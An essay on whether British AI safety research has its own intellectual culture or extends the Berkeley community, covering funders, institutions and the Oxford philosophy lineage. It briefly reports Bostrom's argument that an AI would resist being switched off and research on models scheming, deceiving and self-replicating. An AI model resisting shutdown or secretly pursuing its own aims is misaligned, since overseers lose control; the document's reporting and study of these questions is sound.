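# Does British AI safety have its own intellectual culture, or is it an extension of the Berkeley community?

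## The two claims and how to test them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. The field has two main hubs, one around Berkeley and San Francisco and the other in London, Oxford and Cambridge. People in the field disagree about whether the British hub has its own intellectual culture or is a branch of the Californian community, with the same ideas, funding and often people.

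AI safety includes alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and AI governance, the study and design of laws, institutions and agreements that control how people build and use AI. The field's scope is less settled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a much wider definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, and argue that people in the field often talk in ways that do not fit it. The dispute about Britain concerns the narrower field that formed around the risk of catastrophe.

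Two overlapping movements supplied many of that field's early members. The rationalist community grew from the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong in the later 2000s. It is centred in Berkeley, and its members care about clear reasoning and AI risk. Effective altruism (EA) began largely in Oxford, among philosophers who wanted to use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. At first that meant helping people in extreme poverty. Justen's primer for journalists, *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes how EA's priorities then changed. Leading effective altruists began giving more weight to future people, and many adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) therefore became a higher priority, and by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers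 ranked rogue AI first.

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, belongs to the same network. It was called Open Philanthropy until recently, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

| Organisation | Place | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Berkeley | Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, the oldest in the field |
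| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Berkeley | Stuart Russell's university centre for alignment research |
| METR | Berkeley | Non-profit that tests frontier models |
| Redwood Research | Berkeley | Non-profit for technical safety research |
| Constellation | Berkeley | Shared offices for safety researchers |
| MATS | Berkeley, second office in London | Research fellowship for newcomers |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | San Francisco | AI companies with safety teams |
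| AI Security Institute (AISI) | London | Government body that tests advanced models |
| Google DeepMind | London | AI company with safety teams |
| Apollo Research | London | Tests models for deception and scheming |
| London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | London | Shared offices for safety researchers |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford, until 2024 | Nick Bostrom's university institute for the study of humanity's long-run prospects |
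| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | University research centre |

### The distinctness claim

The distinctness claim is that the British hub has its own problems, methods and standards of argument. The full claim has three parts, each with a proposed cause. British work is more philosophical because effective altruism grew up among Oxford moral philosophers. It is more academic because universities gave it an early home and because the rationalist social scene is weaker in Britain, so researchers rely less on blogs and friendships when deciding what to believe. It is more concerned with governance because the government is close by and took an early interest. Advocates tend to argue for one part at a time, usually the one about governance.

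That last part is easy to support in 2026. Marta Granados Hernández, in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, reports that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body with access to assess it, and that the institute published its evaluation within a week. AISI also has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to examine models before deployment. Granados Hernández concludes that London is, for now, the best place for an independent review. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can also use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, if the United States and China join in.

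All this is evidence about institutions. London has a government body with unusual access, and a researcher there can meet the officials who use her results. That gives people a reason to pick different problems, but it doesn't show whether they also argue differently or accept different things as proof.

The philosophical part is also complicated, because the philosophy spread beyond Britain. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the field, listed its canon on the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the long-term future, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. All three writers are Oxford philosophers. But the readers Ahmed had in mind were largely computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians and physicists, many of them at technology companies, and Ahmed had met such readers for years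 as a graduate student at Berkeley. If engineers in California and civil servants in London have read the same Oxford books, those books may explain the hubs' similarities better than their differences.

The claim that Britain is more academic has to hold for London's non-profits as well as for Oxford and Cambridge, and the views of Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research in London, are some evidence against it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety researchers drifted away from universities, journals and peer review. Hobbhahn told the magazine that conferences are too slow, because even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years anywhere else. People associate this attitude with Berkeley. But he is only one chief executive, and many people in Oxford and Cambridge departments do publish in journals.

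### The outpost claim

The outpost claim is that the British hub is a branch of the Bay Area community. The evidence for it comes from funders, training programmes and company offices.

According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", and a small circle of donors with EA ties funds training programmes such as MATS and the London-based ARENA. Justen puts the grantmaker's total for AI risk at over $530 million since it made the subject an official focus in 2016. (Coefficient Giving also funds both Transformer and Justen's employer, as both disclose.) These totals cover the whole field, so they show how important one American donor is to it, but not how much British work would stop without that donor. Companies have since begun funding the work too. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s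 $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reports a warning that the chipmaker's investment in British safety research could deepen the country's reliance on American technology.

OpenAI confirmed in March 2026 that London would host its largest research and engineering hub outside the United States, which the law firm CMS (2026) noted with approval. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* is more critical, arguing that American firms bid up the price of the engineers and researchers whom British start-ups need. The article is about the AI industry as a whole, and competition for staff does not by itself make safety research American. But it does mean that a young British researcher's most likely well-paid employer has its headquarters in California.

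Training programmes appear most clearly in the founding statement of LISA, the shared office that opened in London in September 2023. Its founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, gave five reasons for choosing London, and each claim finds some support among them. Three reasons suggest an extension of the Berkeley community. The founders said London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, had regular cohorts of MATS fellows, and had good transport links for visitors from the United States and elsewhere. They also planned partnerships with three Californian centres, Constellation, CHAI and FAR AI. The other two reasons seem to support the claim that Britain has its own culture. The founders cited the government's interest in AI safety and the fact that policy-makers and researchers were all within 30 minutes of one another.

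Their remaining reason was that London had talented people who wanted to work on AI safety but were unable or reluctant to move to the Bay Area because of "visas, partners, family, culture, etc." Researchers who would have moved to Berkeley if they had got a visa are poor evidence for a British school of thought. Those who stayed away because of the culture are better evidence, but the statement gives no figures for either group.

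### One community on two sides of an ocean

A third possibility is that both hubs belong to a single community whose ideas have moved in both directions. Justen describes effective altruism this way, saying that its core ideas came from Oxford philosophy circles, spread to rationalist circles in the Bay Area, and changed under their influence.

People in the two communities were exchanging ideas before either movement existed. In the 1990s Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shane Legg all wrote on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. Bostrom went on to found the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Legg co-founded DeepMind, London's most important AI company. In 2010, at a party after a conference on the future of AI, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who made the first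 major investment in DeepMind within weeks. It is hard to say which community grew out of the other, because Yudkowsky, a Californian rationalist, helped DeepMind get that investment after years of arguing with Bostrom.

Outside critics mostly assume there is a single community. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, describes one "EA formation" that runs through philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, existential-risk research, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. For Rao, people belong to it if a recognisable set of ideas and methods has formed them, wherever they live. In Rao's account, members characteristically put numbers on their uncertainty within a model, lowering an estimate from 80 per cent to 60, for example. They are much less ready to doubt the model itself, including its assumptions about what counts as value, which futures matter and what sort of evidence is admissible.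 Rao, a blogger who has known many of these people for nearly twenty years, offers this as a hypothesis. It is useful here because it can be tested. If British researchers turn out to argue from other premises, or to respect kinds of evidence that Berkeley ignores, the formation is less uniform than Rao thinks.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement who is now among its harshest critics, likewise doesn't distinguish between the hubs. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres described a single vision of the future, created almost entirely by white men at elite universities like Oxford and in Silicon Valley. Critics outside the movement may miss differences that matter to insiders.

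Insiders do see differences within AI safety, but the best-known one is between two camps that both have roots in the Bay Area. Justen describes a long quarrel between the people around Yudkowsky and the people around Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. They still disagree about Anthropic, which many in the first camp consider hypocritical for building what it warns against and many in the second see as the cautious company that might avert disaster. Disagreeing with Yudkowsky therefore doesn't show that a British researcher is independent of Berkeley, where plenty of people disagree with him too.

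### What an epistemic culture is

An epistemic culture is the shared habits a group of researchers uses to produce claims and decide which to accept. Two laboratories studying the same question can have different epistemic cultures if one trusts a result once it has passed peer review and the other trusts it once three respected colleagues have tried and failed to find a flaw in it. The question about British AI safety concerns culture in this sense, so differences in accent or social life count only if they change what people believe.

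The main study of AI safety in these terms is by Ahmed and four colleagues then at Princeton. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices build the community and keep it going. They began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was pouring money into the field through the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed told Overthink that the fund was where they started looking for the people who do AI safety work. They then examined four sites:

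1. online community-building, through web forums and career advice;
2. AI forecasting;
3. AI safety research papers;
4. prize competitions.

Each site feeds the others, as when a student reads a forum, takes the career advice, joins a company or a non-profit, and posts research to the forum for the next student to find. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its observations about close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. By 2025 Ahmed was using a stronger term, "epistemic monoculture", in the title of a talk that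 was also due to present early findings from interviews with alignment researchers, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's notice of *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025).

On its face this favours the third possibility, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from it about geography. Its four sites are channels such as a web forum or a prize competition, which are equally open to readers in Cambridge and Oakland. The study looked for the community where it gathers, so it found the people who gather there. Starting from one EA-aligned fund's grants adds to this bias. It would be easy to miss a British civil servant or engineering professor who works on AI risk but never applied for such a grant and never posts on the forums, and the distinctness claim depends on such people. The work also began before AISI existed. The study does establish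 that the two hubs share the channels through which ideas spread, so similarities between them need no further explanation, but a lasting difference would.

In the Hendrix interview, Ahmed said that the United States and, more recently and to a lesser extent, Britain have a hegemonic influence in AI safety, and attributed this to where the companies and researchers are. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues among the scholars who find the field ideologically homogeneous, then notes that it has since broadened to include technical work on governance and ideas from system safety. If Britain contributed more than its share to that broadening, this would support the distinctness claim.

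### Four tests

Four questions can separate the claims. They concern origin, content, dependence and persistence, and a hub could pass one and fail another.

One test is where an idea began. It is the easiest test to apply and probably the weakest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky together, which splits the credit between Oxford and California. Ideas also spread. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that destroys humanity as a side effect of making paperclips, appeared in a philosophy paper in 2003 and is now shared across the field. An idea's origin would support the claim that British AI safety is distinct only if the idea started in Britain and remained more prominent there than elsewhere.

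A test of content compares the hubs' choice of problems, methods and standards of proof. These come closest to what people mean by a culture, but comparing unlike organisations can mislead. AISI and MIRI differ enormously, though much of that difference would exist between any government department and any small research institute. METR and Apollo are a fairer pair, since both are independent bodies that test frontier models. According to Granados Hernández's article for CEPA, METR specialises in autonomous replication and Apollo in deceptive behaviour. That looks more like a division of labour within one field than like two schools of thought.

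The test of dependence is what would change in Britain if American money, staff or model access disappeared, with each considered separately. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with AISI and the British research agency ARIA among the sources. That weakens the outpost claim's first support, although the finding is global and also covers Canadian, Australian, American and European bodies. Britain looks more dependent on America for model access, because AISI cannot compel companies to cooperate and so needs American consent to test American models. Dependence also doesn't settle where a group's ideas come from, since a group can think for itself on foreign grants or import all its opinions while funding itself.

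The test of persistence is whether newcomers adopt local habits or keep their own. Suppose an engineer leaves a San Francisco company for AISI. Within a year she may be writing safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and thinking first about what a minister could do with her results. Or she may still be doing the same work for the same readers on the same forums. The first outcome would mean that the place changes how people work, but turnover makes this hard to observe. Fox and colleagues expected many of LISA's members to be short-term visitors, often from the United States, and Herbie Bradley, a Cambridge doctoral student who helped to set up AISI, is now founding a company in San Francisco. The best evidence would come from studying the same researchers before and after a move like the engineer's.

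## Oxford moral philosophy and the universities

The strongest historical evidence that British AI safety has its own intellectual culture comes from moral philosophy. Several of the arguments that first persuaded people to spend their careers on AI risk came from Oxford and passed from one philosopher to the next over about thirty years. It is less clear whether these arguments still make British researchers think differently from Californian ones.

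### Parfit on future people

This line of thought begins with Derek Parfit, who spent his career at Oxford. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, ranks him among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked what people now alive owe to people who don't exist yet, though his argument doesn't involve AI.

Parfit thought that if I leave broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later, it is no excuse that the child didn't exist when I left it. He argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space, though distant events are harder to predict. Economists often disagree in practice, because they discount future harms by a few per cent a year. Parfit pointed out that at a rate of five per cent, a single death next year outweighs a billion deaths five centuries from now, and he took this as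 proof that the discount rate is indefensible.

Parfit also noticed that our choices affect who will exist. Anyone conceived a month later would have been a different person. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who has a child now and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so her actual child, whose life is worth living, is no worse off for her decision. Parfit still believed it would have been better if she had waited. He concluded that we need a principle about which outcomes are better that doesn't rest on harm to any particular person. Extinction raises the same difficulty, since the people who would never be born aren't particular people. This is why philosophers in the tradition talk much more about the value of outcomes than about victims.

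Near the end of the book Parfit compares three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Most people, he thought, believe that the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. The 99 per cent war would leave survivors who could continue that history, while the war that kills everyone would end it.

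People need not be utilitarians to accept this. Utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, but Parfit pointed out that people who care more about science, art or justice should agree with them, because the greatest achievements of those kinds probably lie in the future. He had less success finding a moral theory to support the conclusion. If more happiness is always better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, looked for a theory that avoided it, and admitted that he had not found one. His successors therefore inherited his view of extinction without an agreed theory of why it is true.

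### Bostrom's arithmetic

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher whose Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, turned Parfit's comparison into a rule for setting priorities. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines existential risk to include permanent global tyranny as well as extinction. Bostrom estimated the expected value of reducing that risk by multiplying what is at stake by how much an action changes its probability.

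His cautious estimate supposes that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. That makes $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some project reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of $10^{-8}$:

$$10^{16} \text{ lives} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8} \text{ lives}$$

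By Bostrom's estimate of the future, the project is worth a hundred million lives. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the project is still worth a hundred thousand lives, which few charities could match. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later applied the same reasoning to real spending and estimated that the early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost about fourteen cents per expected life saved.

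One objection, which appeared on Oxford University's practical ethics blog, keeps this kind of arithmetic but changes the model. Bostrom's sum treats the long future as fairly safe once humanity has survived the present danger. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, $r$, and that the centuries grow steadily in value, from $v$ to $2v$ to $3v$ and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of surviving it by $fr$. The future that survival protects has an expected value of $v/r^2$, because later centuries may well never arrive. Multiplying the two gives

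$$fr \times \frac{v}{r^2} = \frac{fv}{r}$$

Removing all of this century's risk is worth five times the value of a single century if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and five hundred times if it is 0.2 per cent. So the more dangerous you think the world is, the less you should care about making it safer for one century. Most people in the field reason the opposite way.

Defenders reply that the risk won't stay constant. They think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will become much safer if it survives. Parfit had already written that the next few centuries would be the most important in history. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, Parfit's former doctoral student, put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and he too thought humanity could get past the danger. This reply preserves the astronomical numbers, but it makes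 them depend on a forecast about the distant future that nobody can test.

### The founding of effective altruism

Ord started with the ethics of giving rather than with extinction. At a 2016 conference, he and MacAskill described how their movement began. In 2005 Ord wrote a graduate essay at Oxford on whether we ought to give up a luxury whenever that would save a life, and came to feel that he should take the question seriously himself. He promised to give away most of what he earned. In 2009 he met MacAskill, a younger student on the same course he had taken, in a college graveyard. They had planned to meet for an hour but stayed for five, and Ord talked about intestinal worms, quality-adjusted life years (a measure used in health economics), and existential risk. MacAskill remembered thinking that Ord was "literally insane" on the last subject.

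They launched Giving What We Can later that year, with 23 founding members who pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, followed in 2011, and then an umbrella body, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The wider movement took its name from the Centre.

Effective altruists came to AI by way of global poverty, and their habit of comparing causes by size made the change possible. Ord told the conference that the utilitarians had taken it very seriously when one problem was ten or a hundred times bigger than another, and that effective altruists shared this habit. By this comparison, a future of $10^{16}$ lives outweighs almost any other cause. Ord also says in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* that the vision of a vast and wonderful future inspires him to think about risk.

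### How the training shows

A researcher with this background chooses a problem differently from most scientists. Before asking what she is good at, she asks how much is at stake, how likely the harm is and how many people already work on it. Because the stakes are higher, she will usually study a flaw that might let an AI system escape human control rather than one that makes a hiring program unfair, even though the unfair program is certain to hurt people and the other flaw may never matter. She will regard this choice as the result of a calculation, while her critics attribute it to a taste for science fiction.

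She also argues from invented cases. Parfit's wars and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser leave out everything except the feature in dispute, so that a reader can see whether a principle gives the right answer. In his concluding chapter Parfit lists the kinds of argument he has used, among them pointing to facts "whose moral significance has been overlooked", and he suspected that many such arguments had yet to be found. Inventing cases was useful in the 2000s, when nobody had a powerful AI system to experiment on. Its obvious weakness is that the author decides what to leave out, and no observation can show that she left out the wrong thing.

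Oxford moral philosophers also write up their work for other philosophers. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) lists journals that have discussed his own movement, including *Philosophy and Public Affairs* and *Utilitas*, and then says that a meaningful debate requires people to agree on what they are talking about. Greaves takes this concern further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asking whether a catastrophe should count as existential because of how much value the world actually loses or because of how much it loses in expectation, and, if the latter, which probabilities we should use. People who disagree about the definition will fund different research, though an engineer may find the question fussy. For example, a lasting world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition but not on one that counts only extinction.

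The blogger Rao complained that people across the network adjust the numbers inside a model but seldom doubt the model itself. The objection on the Oxford blog is a clear counterexample. It may show only that academic philosophers win credit by attacking each other's assumptions, but the view that British AI safety has its own intellectual culture would lead us to expect that habit, so it gives that view some support.

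### The traffic with California

This philosophy is hard to call British because Californians were involved in it from early on. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias from its start in 2006. The blog's two main writers were Robin Hanson, an economist in Virginia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lived in California. Oxford philosophers wrote few of its important posts. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding texts of LessWrong, the rationalist community's central website.

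One puzzle shows how ideas moved between them. In 2007 Yudkowsky described on Overcoming Bias a stranger who threatens to do harm on an unimaginable scale unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but if the threatened harm is large enough, even a minute probability of it outweighs the loss of five dollars. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging. It is a problem for anyone who relies on calculations like Bostrom's, and Bostrom wrote it up as a short dialogue for the journal *Analysis* in 2009. His version kept the same idea but was shorter, had a different mugger and appeared where professional philosophers would read it.

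Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) for Oxford University Press, and it contains two chapters by Yudkowsky, who never went to university. The two later wrote a chapter together on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook. A small group in Oxford chose the name "effective altruism" by a vote in December 2011, but Yudkowsky had written of an "effective altruist" in 2007, and a contributor to the wiki of an earlier mailing list of his had used the phrase in 2003. Yudkowsky has said it would give him too much credit to say he coined it.

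In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined these ideas. He argued that an AI system could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Since it might also improve itself very quickly, its makers might get only one chance to choose its goals well. The idea of rapid self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The point about resources draws heavily on work by Steve Omohundro, a Californian computer scientist. One solution Bostrom considers is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that.

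Bostrom added a great deal of his own in *Superintelligence*, particularly by sorting the possibilities and saying which conclusions depended on which assumptions. The book was by an Oxford professor and published by a university press, and many scientists read it who would not have read a long series of blog posts. That was an important contribution, but it also made the ideas easier to adopt abroad, since a reader in San Francisco could take in all of them without acquiring any British habits of thought.

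Philosophers have moved too. Amanda Askell, a Scot with a graduate degree from Oxford, leads the work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models in San Francisco. Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems might seek power, then finished a doctorate at Oxford and joined Anthropic in 2025. Owain Evans, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, now runs a research group in Berkeley. Someone who wants to apply moral philosophy to the behaviour of a real AI system has at least as good a reason to live in San Francisco as in Oxford.

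Stuart Russell's birthplace explains very little about his centre at Berkeley, although people sometimes mention him as another British influence there. Transformer includes him with Bostrom among the established academics who brought alignment to mainstream machine-learning researchers. He grew up in England and read physics at Oxford, but he did his doctorate at Stanford and has taught at Berkeley since 1986.

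Oxford has a strong claim to have originated longtermism and the case for prioritizing existential risk, and a shared claim to the early theory of dangerous AI. But these ideas did not remain more prominent in Britain than elsewhere, which they also had to do to count as evidence of a separate culture.

### Oxford after the institute

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Bostrom left the university. The Global Priorities Institute, which Greaves had founded to study the same questions in a more conventional academic way, closed in 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute's conflict with Oxford is a problem for the view that British AI safety is distinctive because it is based in universities, since this was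 its most famous university institute.

Some of the work continues. Ord moved to another part of Oxford University, where he studies AI governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, had already become independent. The closest successor in style is Forethought, a small non-profit where MacAskill works. It is based in Oxford but is not part of the university.

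*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is a good example of Forethought's work. They note that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing hundreds of times faster than the amount humans can do, so total research effort could rise abruptly once AI can replace human researchers. They argue that this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

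MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, while people still think and hold meetings at the usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day, and governments would have had a few months at most to respond to each new weapon. They then list decisions that a similar period might force on people: what to do about new weapons of mass destruction, how to stop a small group using AI to seize power, who may claim resources in space, and what we owe to digital minds if they can suffer.

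The paper accepts that some problems can wait until better AI can help solve them. But it argues that other decisions will come before that AI arrives, or will determine who controls it, and that people should prepare for those now. It concludes that making AI systems do what their developers intend is only part of the task.

The paper, which Forethought published on its own website, is recognisably in the style of Parfit and Bostrom. It relies on a thought experiment, a ranking by stakes and a careful division of cases, with no laboratory work. It is also broader than much of Berkeley's work, because researchers around Yudkowsky's institute long treated alignment as the first priority. However, I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is still central to the paper, and Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's best-known researchers, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

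### Whether British work is more academic

Cambridge kept its university centres. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there in 2012. Price and Tallinn had met the year before at a conference in Copenhagen, where they shared a taxi and Tallinn told Price he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

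Tallinn had got this view largely from reading Yudkowsky, to whose institute he also donated. Rees, a British scientist, had reached his own views independently of Berkeley. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of getting through the twenty-first century without a serious setback, and he worried at least as much about biology as about computers. The Cambridge centre reflects both its rationalist and its British scientific origins, studying pandemics and environmental collapse as well as AI.

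A second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in 2016 with money from a British charitable trust. Researchers from both centres helped write *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in the journal *Science*. The paper argues that developers too often publish a single overall score for an AI system and keep the detailed results to themselves, which makes it hard to know where the system will fail. If a program answers 90 per cent of medical questions correctly, for example, a doctor can't tell from that score whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in questions about children.

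An Oxford study led by Andrew Bean, a doctoral student, examined the related problem of whether the tests developers use on language models measure what they are supposed to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the study passed peer review for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and came with a checklist for test designers.

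Another Oxford academic, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, led a paper criticising the field's evidence about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Summerfield, who also works at AISI, and his team compared this research to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those researchers, who wanted their apes to talk, read too much into the animals' behaviour. In the passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield's team warns that people who already fear rogue AI may make the same mistake, especially when they know one another.

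Work on measurement is probably the best evidence that British academics have brought their own standards to AI safety. It comes more from psychology and statistics than from Oxford ethics, and the researchers who do it distrust impressive anecdotes. It is not exclusively British, since Burnell's co-authors included Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who belong to neither the British hub nor the Bay Area community. Counts of papers by university are a better guide to how common such work is than a few examples.

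Meanwhile, much of the field has left universities in both countries. One reason is money. Less than a decade ago, as Transformer notes, a handful of graphics processors (the chips used for training) was enough to train a language model, but by 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000. Many researchers also believe they have to join a company to work on the best systems. Others are in a hurry. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, told the magazine that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there isn't time to stand around writing papers.

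David Krueger's experience casts some doubt on the idea that Britain resisted the habit of bypassing academic publishing. In 2023, while he was teaching machine learning at Cambridge, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and that they were too busy. Krueger thought not publishing was a mistake, but he argued this on LessWrong because the people he wanted to persuade would read it there. He has since moved to Montreal.

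The claim that British AI safety is more academic is therefore true of some people but false of many. Oxford and Cambridge have academics who publish in journals and care about validity, but so do Berkeley and Stanford. London's non-profits publish in much the same way as Berkeley's.

### Rival views in Oxford

Oxford academics also disagree about whether AI safety has chosen the right problem. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter are professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, where they work on ethics, law and regulation. In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the technology's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) said in *No need to wait for the future* that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems.

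Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) returned to the subject in October 2026 with *AI's existential crisis*, by which time the companies themselves were warning of existential risk. They argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more from those companies than promises of economic growth. The argument doesn't depend on whether the warnings are right. If the companies believe them, the public is taking a terrible risk in return for a share of GDP, and if they don't, the public has even less reason to trust them.

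Governments already subsidise AI companies through tax breaks, land, water, electricity and weaker laws. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Wachter argues that governments should make companies predict how much a subsidised product will improve people's happiness, and then hold them to the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about European subsidies in *Rethinking EU AI policy*. Like the effective altruists, they want to measure wellbeing, but they are concerned with citizens who are alive now and have rights, not with Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives.

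A month before Mittelstadt and Wachter's article, the university published a very different one, *Flying blind into the AI age*, by Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety. Osborne and Barez (2026) describe an urgent need for better tools to measure whether advanced AI systems are safe. Osborne has taken extreme risks from AI seriously for years. Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* reports that Osborne and a younger colleague, Michael Cohen, warned a House of Commons committee that AI could "kill everyone". Cohen later went to work at Russell's centre in Berkeley.

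Osborne's fears about AI are closer to those of many people in Berkeley than to those of Mittelstadt and Wachter, who are also in Oxford. Researchers who study present harms and researchers who study catastrophe have the same quarrel in American universities, so it doesn't separate Britain from California. But a student who arrives in Oxford worried about AI will meet professors who think she is worried about the wrong thing, and she may have to answer them.

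## Governance research and campaigning in London

Policy researchers in London who work outside the universities have to answer civil servants' questions about what a minister could do about a risk from AI, which law would allow it and what it would cost. The claim that British AI safety is unusually concerned with governance depends largely on the idea that such questions change what people study.

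### How officials shape research

An official with a fortnight to prepare a minister for a summit might need to know whether companies should have to report accidents involving AI. She would ring a researcher she trusts rather than read a journal article, and the researcher would send her four pages on the options and the regulators that could enforce them. If the pages were useful, she would ring again. After a few years of this, the researcher might spend six months on secondment to a department or join the civil service permanently.

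Someone who works this way learns to prefer problems a government can act on. An official can't use Bostrom's ranking of problems by stakes if her department has no power over any of those near the top. The researcher also has a reason to stay on good terms with the people she advises, which may make her slower to tell them their whole approach is wrong.

Some people have moved between governance research and government. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), once worked in the Cabinet Office on secondment. Jade Leung helped to run GovAI in its early years, then worked for OpenAI in San Francisco before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. In 2025 she was the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her career is evidence both for a distinct British culture and for the view that British AI safety is an extension of the Berkeley community.

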